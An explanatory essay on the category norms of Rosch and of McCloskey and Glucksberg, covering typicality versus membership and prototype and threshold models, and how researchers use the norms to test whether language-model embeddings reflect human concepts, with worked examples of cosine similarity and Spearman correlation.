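# The category norms of Rosch and of McCloskey and Glucksberg as tests of machine concepts, and their limits

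## Categories, typicality and the tools used to compare people with models

Category norms are published tables of how people, on average, judge words against the names of categories such as birds or furniture. English speakers agree that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is, but they disagree about whether bookends are furniture. Eleanor Rosch asked American students to rate hundreds of words for how well each fitted its category. A few years later, in *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked the same students twice whether items such as bookends belonged to a category, and the students often changed their answers. Computer scientists, most visibly Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, now use these tables to judge whether language models have concepts like those of people.

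A category is a set of things that people treat as being of one kind. An item, which psychologists also call an exemplar, is a word that people judge against a category name, such as "robin" for bird. An item's typicality, which Rosch called goodness of example, is how good an example of the category people take it to be. A membership judgment is a yes-or-no answer about whether the item belongs to the category.

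### The classical view and the case against it

Until about 1970, most psychologists who studied concepts in the laboratory assumed an account that goes back to Aristotle. On this classical view, every category has a definition. Smith and Medin (1981), in *The Classical View*, explain that the features in a definition must be individually necessary, meaning that every member has each of them, and jointly sufficient, meaning that anything with all of them is a member. For example, a figure is a square if and only if it is closed and has four equal sides and equal angles. A feature that members merely happen to share is not part of the definition. Even if no bachelor wore a wedding band, a bare finger would not be part of what makes a man a bachelor, whereas being unmarried would.

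It follows that membership is all or nothing and that all members are equal, so no square is more of a square than another. Smith and Medin add that a category's definition includes the defining features of any broader category it falls under, so whatever defines a bird is also part of the definition of a robin. In principle, then, one could find out whether robins are birds by comparing two lists of features.

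Nobody has managed to list the defining features of many ordinary words. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein made this point in 1953 with the word "game". Competition between teams is not a defining feature, because solitaire is a game. Having a winner is not one either, because ring-around-a-rosy is a game without a winner. Amusement also fails, because professional footballers may not find their matches amusing, and people can whistle for amusement without playing a game.

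Smith and Medin take this argument seriously but do not accept it as a disproof. They point out that saying a concept has no defining features amounts to saying that nobody has found them yet, and researchers may have looked for visible features when they should have looked for abstract or functional ones. They also explain borderline cases. Someone who hesitates over whether a tomato is a fruit may not fully grasp the definition, or may know two definitions, a technical one that makes the tomato a fruit because it has seeds and a common one that makes it a vegetable because of its place in a meal. A concept can therefore have a sharp boundary even when people hesitate over what belongs to it. Smith and Medin end with grave reservations about the classical view but do not discard it.

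Rosch and Mervis (1975) collected data on this dispute in *Family Resemblances*. They took 20 items from each of six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) and had 400 students each list the attributes of six items, with a minute and a half per item. They then counted how many of the 20 items in a category shared each attribute. Four categories had one attribute that applied to all 20 items, and the other two had none. Even an attribute shared by all the items did not necessarily define the category. "You eat it", for example, is true of every fruit but also of many other things. Most of the shared attributes applied to only some members of a category. Wittgenstein had called this pattern a family resemblance, in which different members share different attributes and few or none are common to all. The items that shared the most attributes with the rest of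 their category tended to be the ones that students had rated most typical.

People listing attributes under a time limit write down what comes to mind, so they may omit an abstract defining feature of the kind Smith and Medin discussed, such as being intended for a human to wear. Rosch and Mervis conceded that an ingenious philosopher or psychologist could always invent a definition. Their lists do show, however, that the attributes people readily report do not form a definition.

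### Prototypes

The prototype view holds that a person's concept of bird is a summary of what birds are generally like, instead of the strict boundary proposed by the classical view. A thing counts as a bird if it resembles the summary closely enough. Noba's textbook chapter *Categories and Concepts* describes the summary as a list of weighted features. For birds, wings and feathers have large weights, eating worms has a smaller one, and living in Antarctica has a very small one that is still above zero. A robin matches more of the heavily weighted features than a penguin does, so it is a more typical bird.

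A concept's prototype is an abstraction and need not match any real thing. In *Concepts as Prototypes*, the psychologist James Hampton explains why researchers moved away from identifying the prototype with the best actual member, such as the robin for birds. Apples can be red, green, brown or yellow, and the concept has to allow for all of these, but an apple with all four colours at once would hardly be typical.

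In exemplar theory, the main rival, a person remembers many particular birds and compares a new creature with those rather than with a summary. Because classification still depends on similarity, the theory predicts much the same pattern of good, poor and doubtful examples.

For this reason typicality ratings cannot show which of the two accounts is true. Hampton recalls that Rosch warned in 1978 against confusing typicality effects with the claim that the mind stores prototypes, which she doubted. Shani and colleagues do not take sides either; they use the ratings because they are structured data on which a model can be scored. The ratings alone do not refute the classical view either. Hampton describes a 1983 study in which Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman found people as willing to rate the typicality of odd numbers as that of fruit, although odd numbers have an exact definition.

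### How typical, and whether a member at all

If one odd number can be a better example than another while both are equally odd, then typicality differs from membership. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, illustrates this difference with the robin and the penguin. On a scale of membership from 0 for clear non-members to 1 for clear members, both birds score 1 because practically everyone accepts them as birds, but they differ in typicality.

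The psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith concluded from such cases that the two judgments rest on different mental processes. Hampton thinks this does not follow. A teacher can use the same marks to give students both a grade and a pass or fail, and two students who both pass may have very different grades. In Hampton's threshold model, similarity to the concept plays the part of the marks. Typicality rises steadily with similarity. The chance that people accept an item as a member stays near 0 while similarity is low, climbs through a borderline region, and levels off near 1. Robin and penguin both lie above the borderline region, and bookends lie within it.

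The model works well for most items. Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, searched the Princeton data for exceptions, items that students had accepted more or less often than their typicality would predict. Students accepted whales, porpoises and seals as fish less often than predicted, and tomatoes and olives as fruit more often. Hampton's explanation is that typicality depends more on appearance, while membership depends more on a thing's underlying nature. Association alone can also raise typicality. Orange juice is not a fruit and fever is arguably a symptom rather than a disease, but both had higher typicality than their membership votes would predict.

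For some concepts, the features that make a member typical have no bearing on membership. White hair, a rocking chair and home-baked cookies are typical of a grandmother, but they don't determine whether a woman is one.

The wording of a rating scale can blur the distinction between typicality and membership. In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, Rosch (1975) asked students to rate items from 1, a very good example, to 7, and told them to use 7 both for a very poor example and for something that "is not a member at all". A rating close to 7 may therefore reflect either opinion.

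### Why researchers compare models with these norms

A word like "bird" condenses knowledge of thousands of species into one label, and Shani and colleagues wanted to know whether language models condense meaning the way people do. They needed human judgments of both which items go together and how good an example each one is. They took these from three studies, Rosch's 1973 chapter *On the Internal Structure of Perceptual and Semantic Categories*, her 1975 article, and the 1978 article by McCloskey and Glucksberg, and converted the data into machine-readable form. They prefer these studies to modern crowdsourced data, which they consider noisier, because experts designed the classic experiments. Expert design is a strength, but it does not establish that the ratings, which came from students, represent human concepts in general.

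### From words to numbers: embeddings, cosine similarity and clusters

A language model is a program that learns to predict words from a large amount of text. It turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers it can compute with, called an embedding. Training adjusts these numbers to improve the model's predictions, and words that occur in similar surroundings tend to end up with similar lists. In current models, each list contains hundreds or thousands of numbers.

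A word's static embedding, at the model's input, is the same in every sentence, so "bat" has one list of numbers whether the text is about caves or baseball. A series of processing stages, or layers, then revises this list based on the other words in the text. The resulting contextual embeddings can differ between the two meanings of "bat". Shani and colleagues examined both kinds of embedding. Because the method needs the numbers inside the model, they could not apply it to closed systems such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose makers give access only to the output.

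To measure how alike two embeddings are, researchers usually take the cosine similarity. Each embedding is a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow from a common starting point. The cosine similarity is 1 if two arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. To calculate it, one multiplies the lists number by number, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the arrows' lengths. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with bird at (2, 1), robin at (3, 1) and penguin at (1, 3). For robin and bird, the products add up to 7 and the lengths multiply to about 7.07, so the similarity is 0.99. For penguin and bird, the sum is 5 and the similarity is 0.71, so in this example the robin is more birdlike than the penguin.

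Shani and colleagues use the cosine similarity between an item and its category name as the model's counterpart to a typicality rating, but the two measures match only loosely. Cosine similarity is symmetrical, so "robin" is as close to "bird" as "bird" is to "robin", whereas a typicality rating measures only how good an example the item is of the category. Cosine similarity also does not distinguish a term that is close to "fruit" because it names a fruit from one that, like "orange juice", is close because it comes up in the same conversations.

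The usual tool for membership is clustering, which sorts items into groups by their embeddings alone, without category names. Shani and colleagues use the standard k-means method. The researcher sets the number of groups, here the number of human categories, and the program places that many provisional centres among the embeddings. It assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its items, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The researcher can then measure how well the groups match the human categories, for instance with adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for identical groupings. K-means puts each item in exactly one group, even an item such as bookends that people were unsure about, so the result does not reflect their doubt.

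### Spearman correlation on five birds

Human ratings and cosines are on different scales, so researchers compare how the items rank on each. Spearman correlation, written ρ (rho), measures the agreement between two rankings. It is 1 when they are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. The figures in this example are invented. The ratings follow Rosch's scale, on which 1 is the most typical.

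| Item | Human rating | Human rank | Cosine with "bird" | Model rank | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 1.1 | 1 | 0.52 | 3 | 4 |
| sparrow | 1.2 | 2 | 0.61 | 1 | 1 |
| owl | 2.0 | 3 | 0.48 | 4 | 1 |
| chicken | 4.0 | 4 | 0.55 | 2 | 4 |
| penguin | 4.5 | 5 | 0.40 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 10. With n items and no ties, ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)), which here gives 1 − 60/120, or 0.5. Most of the drop below 1 comes from where the model ranked the chicken. If the model had put it fourth and left the other birds in the same order, the sum would be 2 and ρ would be 0.9.

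Five items are far too few for a real test. Of the 120 ways to order five birds, 27 agree with the human order at 0.5 or better, so a random ranking would do at least this well more than a fifth of the time. Such luck is much rarer with longer lists. The calculation also ignores distances, so the wide gap between owl and chicken in the human ratings counts for no more than the tiny one between robin and sparrow. A low number marks a good example on Rosch's scale, but a high number does on McCloskey and Glucksberg's, which goes up to 10. Correlating Rosch's numbers with cosines without first reversing them gives −0.5 for these five birds.

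## How Rosch collected typicality ratings

Rosch's work on typicality grew out of her research on colour. In the early 1970s she studied how people name and remember colours, partly among the Dani of New Guinea, and concluded that a colour word such as "red" has clear best examples and progressively poorer ones. Human colour vision may explain this, but people have no sense organ specialised for detecting furniture or vegetables. Rosch (1973), in *On the internal structure of perceptual and semantic categories*, argued that everyday categories like these also have better and worse members.

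For that chapter she chose six words from each of eight categories, 48 in all, and asked people how well each word matched their idea or image of the category. She deliberately included very good examples, very poor ones, and some in between. She chose the categories unsystematically, and some were abstract. Raters agree easily on a list like that because they seldom have to decide between two nearly equal items. Two years later, in the first experiment of her 1975 article, she collected ratings for a list more than ten times as long that depended much less on her own choices.

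### How the categories and words got onto the list

Rosch took every concrete noun that occurred at least ten times in a published word count of a large sample of written English. A category qualified if at least five of its members were among these nouns. It also had to be concrete, by which she meant that a picture could represent each member unequivocally. She required this because she planned to use pictures in later experiments, and it ruled out common categories such as relatives and numbers.

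Only 17 categories passed, which surprised Rosch, and she then dropped seven under three further rules. She excluded parts of a larger whole, such as parts of the body or of a building; categories with an ambiguous name, such as "animal", which people often use to mean "mammal"; and categories that cut across many others, such as food. The remaining ten were fruit, birds, vehicles, vegetables, sports, tools, toys, furniture, weapons and clothing.

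Rosch took her words from production norms, which record the items that people name for a category. William Battig and William Montague had published these norms in 1969, after giving 442 people half a minute per category to write down the members that came to mind. Rosch used every word that at least ten of these people had written, then drew rarer answers at random until each category had between 50 and 60 words. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021), in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, count 565 words in the ten lists, from 50 vehicles to 60 each of furniture, tools, toys and weapons.

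This method explains some of the odder entries. Rosch removed jokes and words that came from mishearing the category name, but she did not check whether the remaining words were true members. Bats are on the bird list because someone who was asked for birds wrote "bat". Shoes are on the weapon list and elevators on the vehicle list for the same reason. The lists therefore sample what Americans said in the 1960s when they heard a category name, including their mistakes.

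### What the raters read and did

The raters were students in three psychology classes, who filled in the forms as part of their class work. They listed their country of birth and the places they had lived since on a cover sheet. Rosch discarded the forms of students who were not native English speakers or had not finished, which left 209 people. Of these, 131 had lived mainly on the west coast of the United States and 78 mainly on the east coast. Each person rated all 565 words, so the published averages are based on about 118,000 judgments.

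Each category had its own page, with its name at the top and the words in a column underneath. Each student got the pages in a different random order. Within a page, 116 students saw the words in one random order and the rest saw them in another. Students could look over the whole list before rating any word, so a rating may reflect the other words on the page as well as the category.

Rosch and Mervis gave almost the same instructions to people who rated pictures, so their wording shows how Rosch put the question. Raters first imagined a true red, then an orangish red and a purple red, and read that "some reds are redder than others". They then read that a retriever or a German shepherd is a very "doggy dog" and a Pekinese is less so. Raters were not supposed to judge by liking, since a person may prefer to own a Pekinese without thinking it the best example of a dog. They then marked each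 word from 1, for a very good example, through 4, for a moderate fit, to 7. Rosch told them not to worry about their reasons, or about whether other people would agree.

By the time students reached the first word, they had read that categories have better and worse members and had seen two examples. Someone who thought all birds were equally birds could still have written 1 in every blank, but nothing on the page suggested doing so. Rosch concluded that everyday categories have internal structure because students found the task meaningful and agreed closely on the answers. Their agreement is good evidence that they understood the question in the same way, but weaker evidence that they think of categories as graded when nobody has asked them to. People also rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, even though all odd numbers are equally odd.

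### The finished lists

The table gives part of the fruit list. Rosch's averages come from *Prototype frames* (Schuster, 2022), which rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. The table converts them back to the original scale, correct to about a tenth of a point. It also gives averages from *Prototypicality norms for 28 semantic categories* (Uyeda and Mandler, 1980), which repeated the exercise with students in San Diego.

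| Fruit | Rosch | Uyeda and Mandler |
|---|---|---|
| orange | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| apple | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| pear | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| peach | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| strawberry | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| pineapple | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| watermelon | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| fig | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| raisin | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| coconut | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| avocado | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| tomato | 5.6 | 5.3 |

At the top of Rosch's fruit list, the ratings for orange, apple, pear and peach are within about a tenth of a point of one another, whereas those for raisin and coconut are more than a full point apart. A rank correlation ignores the size of these gaps. The first few ranks can also mean little. In Rosch's vehicle list, one of several whose top and bottom Evans and Green (2006) reprint in *Categorisation and idealised cognitive models*, "automobile" came first and "car" fourth, with station wagons and trucks in between, although the two words name the same thing.

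The bird list begins with robin, sparrow, bluejay, bluebird and canary. The last ten items, ranked 45th to 54th, are duck, peacock, egret, chicken, turkey, ostrich, titmouse, emu, penguin and bat. Bats are not birds, but the ranking does not show where the birds end. The students could not mark that boundary because a rating of 7 could mean either a very poor example of the category or not a member at all.

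The titmouse is also out of place. The students rated it less typical than the ostrich, although it is a small songbird with most of the qualities that make a robin typical. Probably many of them did not know the word, or recognized only the "mouse" in it. The scale had no option for "I don't know this one", so a low rating can reflect a person's vocabulary as much as the bird.

### Reliability, and a second set of norms

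To check the ratings, Rosch split the 209 students at random into two halves, averaged each half's ratings and correlated the averages. The correlation was at least 0.97 in every category. The correlation between west coast and east coast students was at least 0.92. Students agreed most closely on the best examples, and in nine of the ten categories 95% of them gave the top item a 1. Six of the ten categories had also appeared in the 1973 chapter, and in all six the original items kept the same order even though dozens of others had been added.

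These correlations are between averages over large groups, and averaging cancels most of the differences between raters. They show that another group of similar students would produce nearly the same table, but they are much weaker evidence about whether any two students agreed.

Uyeda and Mandler tested whether a different group would produce the same table. They took 28 categories from Battig and Montague, including all ten of Rosch's, and used the first 30 words listed for each, 840 in all. Their raters were 100 introductory psychology students at the University of California at San Diego, and 50 of them rated each category. The instructions followed Rosch's but also asked students to imagine teaching a child what a dog is, and to give a low number to any dog they would point out to the child.

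Across the ten shared categories, the average ratings from the two studies correlated at 0.89 and the rank orders at 0.87. The averages agreed best for weapons, at 0.95, and correlated at 0.93 for fruit. Even so, on a seven-point scale, the San Diego students rated figs about a point and a half less typical than Rosch's students did.

The two sets of ratings agreed least on birds, with correlations of 0.71 for the averages and 0.66 for the ranks. The San Diego students put the dove first, with an average of 2.04, whereas Rosch's students had put it seventh. No bird had an average as good as the best items in most other categories. Part of the reason for the poor agreement may be that Uyeda and Mandler used only the 30 birds that people named most often, which left out the penguin, the ostrich and the bat. Without clear cases at the bottom, the order depends on finer comparisons, such as hawk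 against cardinal. Even within San Diego, the ranks that two random halves of the raters gave to birds correlated at only 0.78, against an average of 0.90 over all 28 categories. Thrush and starling, both ordinary songbirds, were rated less typical than duck, which seems to reflect which words the students knew.

Rosch's students and those in San Diego agreed least about birds, the textbook example of a category with typical members. Researchers who score a model on birds should take this disagreement into account.

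### Is typicality just frequency?

People hear about robins more often than about emus, so typicality ratings might mostly reflect how familiar a word is. In 1976, Carolyn Mervis, Jack Catlin and Rosch compared the ratings with production norms, which measure how readily people name each member of a category, and with counts of how often each word occurs in print. The ratings correlated with the production norms but not with the word counts.

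Uyeda and Mandler found much the same in their larger set. Typicality had an average rank correlation of 0.55 with production frequency but only 0.20 with word frequency. Both correlations varied widely by category. The correlation with production frequency was 0.87 for countries and 0.06 for toys. The correlation with word frequency was 0.69 for metals and −0.46 for kinds of money, where more common words tended to be worse examples.

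Uyeda and Mandler explain why the low correlations between typicality and word frequency need some caution. The word count they used left out two-word names such as "dollar bill" and did not separate the meanings of a word, so the count for "orange" included both the fruit and the colour. A poor example of a category may have a common name because the word has another meaning, which would lower the correlation or even make it negative. The textbook page *Nature of Categories* gives a simpler argument that frequency alone cannot explain typicality. People see both rugs and tables every day, but they consider tables much better examples of furniture.

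Production frequency is harder to separate from typicality. Items that people name quickly also tend to be ones they consider typical, and Uyeda and Mandler advise experimenters to vary one measure while holding the other constant. Researchers cannot use Rosch's lists to determine which matters, because she drew her words from production norms. Hampton later separated the two measures experimentally in *Associative and Similarity-based Processes in Categorization Decisions*. He interpreted the result as showing that people who categorise words under time pressure both retrieve learned associations, which production frequency tracks, and judge similarity, which typicality tracks.

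### What the ratings predict

Rosch argued that the ratings reflect how people use concepts, and not only how students answer a questionnaire. To support this, she relied on tasks in which nobody mentions typicality.

In sentence verification, people read a statement such as "A robin is a bird" and decide as fast as they can whether it is true. For the 1973 chapter, Rosch found that they answered sooner when the item was a good example of its category. Lance Rips, Edward Shoben and Edward Smith confirmed and extended this in the same year with 12 items from each of three categories. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation for the delay on poor examples, since everyone knows that a penguin is a bird. The classical view doesn't predict the delay either, because it implies that the check should take equally long for every member.

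Most of the 1975 article concerns priming, which means giving people information shortly before a task to see whether it speeds them up. Rosch had first used the method with colours. People decided whether two patches were the same, and sometimes they learned the name of the colour in advance. This made them faster when both patches were a good red, for example, and slower when both were a poor red. The name must have led them to expect something closer to a good red than a poor one.

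For everyday categories she replaced the patches with pairs of words or pictures, which she chose from the good, middling and poor ranges of her new norms. The category name came two seconds before the pair, and participants decided whether the two things belonged to the same category. Advance notice again had different effects on good and poor examples, and for pairs of identical items the pattern closely resembled the one for colours. Rosch then ran several checks:

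- She asked whether people had responded differently to the poor examples simply because they did not regard them as members. She concluded that this did not explain the effect.
- She presented the name at the same moment as the pair, leaving no time to form an expectation. For identical pairs the selective effect depended on hearing the name first. For other pairs part of it remained, which suggested that typicality also influences the decision itself once people have seen both items.
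- She changed the question from whether the items belonged to the same category to whether they were physically identical. The effect of advance notice disappeared, so the name does not seem to call up anything as specific as a picture to be matched line by line.

Rosch concluded that a category name brings to mind something that resembles the good examples more than the poor ones. In these experiments, one group of students' ratings predicted how quickly another group responded, so the ratings are much more than opinions. However, Rosch compared high, medium and low ranges, and her results do not show that the difference between the third and eighth items on a list affects how people think.

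### The family resemblance score

To measure how closely typicality follows shared attributes, Rosch and Mervis had students list attributes for 20 items in each of six categories, then scored each item from these lists. Before the scoring, two judges removed plainly false attributes. They also added an attribute to an item when it obviously applied but students had listed it only for other items. They could not add attributes that no student had listed, and they made few changes.

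Each attribute then received a weight equal to the number of items in the category that had it, from 1 to 20. An item's family resemblance score is the sum of the weights of its attributes. The table below shows the calculation for a category of four vehicles with invented attribute lists. Each cell holds the weight of an attribute that the item has.

| Attribute | car | bicycle | bus | sled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
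| carries people | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| has wheels | 3 | 3 | 3 | – |
| people keep one at home | 3 | 3 | – | 3 |
| has a motor | 2 | – | 2 | – |
| you pedal it | – | 1 | – | – |
| runs to a timetable | – | – | 1 | – |
| slides on snow | – | – | – | 1 |
| you pull it by a rope | – | – | – | 1 |
| **Score** | **12** | **11** | **10** | **9** |

All four vehicles have four attributes, and the car scores highest because the others share more of its attributes. In the real data, too, typical and untypical items had about the same number of attributes.

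Rosch's students ranked these vehicles in the order car, bus, bicycle, sled. The invented scores swap the bus and the bicycle, so their Spearman correlation with the students' ranking is 0.8. Over the real lists of 20 items, Rosch and Mervis found correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons.

Adding the weights assumes that an attribute's importance grows by the same amount with each extra item that has it, whether the count rises from one to two or from 18 to 19. Rosch and Mervis saw no particular reason to believe this, so they repeated the calculation with the natural logarithm of each weight. An attribute that only one item has then adds nothing to the score, since the logarithm of 1 is 0. In the example, the scores become 4.28 for the car, 3.58 for the bicycle, 3.18 for the bus and 2.48 for the sled, in the same order as before. The correlations in the real data also hardly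 changed, and lay between 0.84 and 0.93.

Rosch and Mervis had noticed that when audiences heard that furniture or clothing has few attributes common to all members, people tended to insist that there must be many, even when they could not name one without exceptions. The attribute lists offered an explanation. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common and the five least typical had two. For clothing the figures were 21 and none. Someone who thinks of shirts and trousers on hearing "clothing" will find many shared attributes and may assume that neckties and wristwatches share them too.

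Rosch and Mervis also predicted that typical items would have fewer ties to other categories. To test this, they asked another 400 students to name three categories for each item and measured how far the intended category dominated the answers. It dominated more for more typical items, with correlations between 0.67 for vegetables and 0.83 for furniture.

The correlation between shared attributes and typicality doesn't show that shared attributes cause typicality. People already knew categories such as furniture before the experiments, and both measures may depend on something else, such as which items they met first. Rosch and Mervis therefore made up categories of letter strings, so that they could control how many letters each string shared with the others. Participants learned the strings with widely shared letters sooner, and afterwards rated them as more typical. Because Rosch and Mervis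 set the shared letters before participants learned the categories, this result supports the causal reading, although letter strings are much simpler than objects such as chairs.

A further analysis by Rosch and Mervis comes closest to what researchers now do with embeddings. For each of five categories, 15 people rated the similarity of every pair of items on a nine-point scale, with the category name included as an item. A scaling program turned these ratings into a map on which similar words lay close together. The category name and the most typical items lay near the centre of each map. In three dimensions, the rank correlation between an item's family resemblance and its closeness to the centre was between 0.89 and 0.95. The cosine test assumes that typical items also lie near the name of their category in a model's embeddings.

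## How McCloskey and Glucksberg measured disagreement about membership

The lower end of Rosch's scale mixed typicality with membership. At Princeton, McCloskey and Glucksberg separated the two by asking some students how typical an item was and others whether it was a member of the category.

### Three groups of students

The experiment used 540 pairs of an item and a category name, such as apple and fruit, from 18 categories. Seven of the categories were also on Rosch's list, and an eighth, carpenter's tools, was a narrower version of one of hers. The other ten included fish, insects, diseases, sciences and weather phenomena. Some pairs, such as cucumber and furniture, were included for comparison because the item was clearly not a member of the category.

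Sixty-four paid undergraduates took part. Thirty of them answered yes or no to all 540 pairs, in mixed order, and did so again about a month later. Another 24 rated typicality, one category at a time, on a scale on which 10 was the most typical.

The last ten students looked for pairs in which the item and the category overlap only in part. Some knives are weapons and others are for spreading butter, so two people who disagree about whether a knife is a weapon may be thinking of different knives, even if neither doubts where the category ends. The published appendix omits every pair that any of these students marked as partly overlapping, which leaves 492. Only ten carpenter's tools remain, presumably because other trades use most of the same tools.

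### How to read the appendix

After each item's name, the appendix lists, in order, its average typicality, the modal response (the answer most students gave), the proportion of non-modal responses (the share of answers that went against the majority), and within-subject inconsistency (the share of students who changed their answer between the two sessions).

Every student accepted car as a vehicle and rejected apartment, and none changed their answer the second time. Parachute, with an average typicality of 4.38, was less clear. Only 52% of the answers were yes, and 30% of the students changed theirs.

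We can reconstruct the students' answers about the parachute from these percentages. The 30 students answered twice, giving 31 yeses and 29 noes. Nine changed their answers, each giving one yes and one no. The other 22 yeses and 20 noes came from 11 students who said yes both times and 10 who said no both times. About 15 students would have changed their answers if all 30 had guessed, and none would have if all had held firm opinions. The nine who changed fall between these two numbers, and some of the 21 who repeated their answer may also have been guessing, since a guesser gives the same answer twice half the time.

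Two items in one of the lists have almost the same typicality, 8.13 and 8.04, but people accepted the first in 75% of their answers and the second in only 47%. They accepted a third item, with a lower rating of 7.33, in 87%. An item's typicality therefore does not determine whether most people will accept it.

Verheyen, White and Égré (2019) report in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* that 17% of answers over the whole experiment went against the majority and that students changed 12% of their answers. Both averages include the clear cases, on which students agreed and were consistent. On borderline items, students changed their minds up to 22% of the time, according to the textbook page *Nature of Categories*. James Hampton, Danièle Dubois and Wenchi Yeh repeated the procedure in a 2006 study. They found that in the middle of the typicality scale, about 35% of answers went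 against the majority and students changed about 18% of their answers.

### From disagreement to fuzzy sets

McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories are fuzzy sets, with no clear boundary between members and non-members. Lotfi Zadeh introduced the term in 1965 for sets in which membership can take any value from 0 to 1, rather than only 0 or 1 as in an ordinary set. A parachute, for example, might be a vehicle to degree 0.5.

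Disagreement between students would not be enough to support this conclusion, because each student might have an exact boundary that differs from other people's, just as countries have exact but different voting ages. The second session tested this possibility, since students with exact and fixed boundaries would have given the same answers a month later. The students' answers stayed the same for the clear items but changed for some of the doubtful ones. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation for these changes, because it would have affected the clear items too.

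The results still do not show that membership comes in degrees. A student might have an exact boundary at any moment and move it between sessions. The answers were also yes or no, so the 52% for parachute describes the group, not any one student. The figure would be the same if every student thought of a parachute as half a vehicle, or if half of them thought it was a vehicle and the rest did not.

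### Graded ratings for exact categories

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, showed why typicality ratings, though graded for each person, cannot supply the missing evidence that membership is a matter of degree. They used four everyday categories (sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable) and four that seem to have exact definitions (odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure).

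In their first experiment, Armstrong and her co-authors repeated Rosch's 1973 rating task, and people gave graded ratings in all eight categories, even rating 400 a better even number than 798. The second experiment repeated her sentence verification task, and people again responded faster to good examples, even in the exact categories. The third asked new participants whether membership in each category is a matter of degree. These people judged that odd number and the other exact categories are well defined, but still gave graded ratings for them. Those ratings can hardly have expressed degrees of membership, since the same people had just denied that membership in these categories comes in degrees.

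Armstrong and colleagues suggested that a concept may have two parts, a core that determines what belongs and a separate procedure for recognising members. Graded ratings would come from the recognition procedure. They also doubted that any kind of feature list could describe mental categories in general.

This result undermines typicality ratings, including Rosch's, as evidence of graded membership. It casts much less doubt on the yes-or-no answers from Princeton, which are missing from the dataset researchers now use to test language models. Someone who thinks 798 is a poor example of an even number will presumably still say that it is even, and will say so again a month later. The students who judged parachutes were less consistent. However, McCloskey and Glucksberg could not compare the two kinds of category directly, because none of their 18 categories was as exact as odd number.

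Kalish (1992), in *A Re-examination of Graded Membership in Animal and Artifact Categories*, compared animal and artifact categories. He asked 19 students to rate untypical items twice, first for typicality and then for degree of membership. The scale had seven steps, plus a separate box at each end for an absolute answer. For "female", with items such as waitress, about 80% of the membership answers were absolute, compared with 46% of the typicality answers. The students could therefore distinguish membership from typicality, at least for a category with a definition. They gave more graded membership answers for animals than for "female", and many more for vehicles and clothing.

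Typicality may have influenced these graded answers about membership, and Kalish acknowledged that he could not rule this out. When the students judged whether a penguin is a bird, 40% of their answers were graded, compared with fewer than 10% for a hummingbird, although both are clearly birds.

In his second study, which did not use ratings, twenty students read about two people who come across a strange animal and disagree about whether it is, say, a lizard. The students decided whether some fact could prove one of the two people wrong or whether the disagreement was legitimate. Very few accepted a disagreement about an exact category, such as square. Among the animals, 42% accepted a disagreement about lizards and 20% one about dogs. They accepted more disagreements about man-made things such as tools and cups. In a pilot study, many who accepted a disagreement about animals explained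 that the two people might be using different criteria, for example appearance and biology. If so, a category that seems to have one blurred boundary could have several exact ones, each set by a different criterion.

### How closely membership follows typicality

Different students judged typicality and membership, so researchers can use the Princeton appendix to test how well one predicts the other. Hampton used it to test his threshold model, in which people accept an item as a member of a category if it is similar enough to the concept. He left out carpenter's tools, which had too few items, and analysed the remaining 482 pairs in 17 categories.

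Hampton first adjusted the typicality ratings. Students had rated one category at a time, and some lists contained more true members than others, which seems to have shifted how they used the scale. He therefore subtracted a constant from the ratings in each category. He then fitted the equation z = −2.91 + 0.57 × corrected typicality. Here z is a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from its centre, and the share of the area under the curve to the left of z is the predicted share of yes answers.

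| Corrected typicality | z | Predicted share of yes answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.77 | 4% |
| 4 | −0.63 | 26% |
| 5 | −0.06 | 48% |
| 6 | 0.51 | 69% |
| 8 | 1.65 | 95% |
| 9 | 2.22 | 99% |

Moving from 4 to 6 on the typicality scale raises the predicted share by 43 percentage points, while moving from 8 to 9 raises it by only 4.

The predicted and actual shares correlated at 0.927, so typicality accounted for about 86% of the variation in membership answers. The correlation was this high partly because the lists included pairs such as car and animal, which anyone would rate low in typicality and reject. When Hampton kept only the 324 pairs accepted in 5% to 95% of answers, the correlation fell to 0.85.

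The fit also varied by category. Among the borderline items, the correlation was 0.98 for birds but 0.68 for fish and for animals. Items with typicality ratings between 5 and 6 as fish had acceptance rates from 20% to 90%. Other psychologists had cited birds as a category with a clear boundary and therefore probably a definition. Hampton found that the non-birds on the list were much less typical than the birds, so the same curve fits this category without a separate rule.

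### The exceptions

Thirty-six pairs lay far from the curve. They included the whales, tomatoes and orange juice described in an earlier section, and Hampton had several guesses about the rest. Students accepted the hydra (a tiny freshwater animal) and the sampan (a flat-bottomed boat) more often than their typicality predicted. They may have rated these items as less typical because they hardly knew them, while still believing that the items belonged. Students accepted sewing machines, stoves and refrigerators as furniture less often than predicted, perhaps because they thought of them as appliances.

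To test these guesses, Hampton gave the lists to 20 students in Chicago. They marked unfamiliar items and sorted the others into clear members, clear non-members, things that belong "only technically speaking" and things that technically do not belong. They also marked items that were only a part or associate of a member, and items that were better examples of another category.

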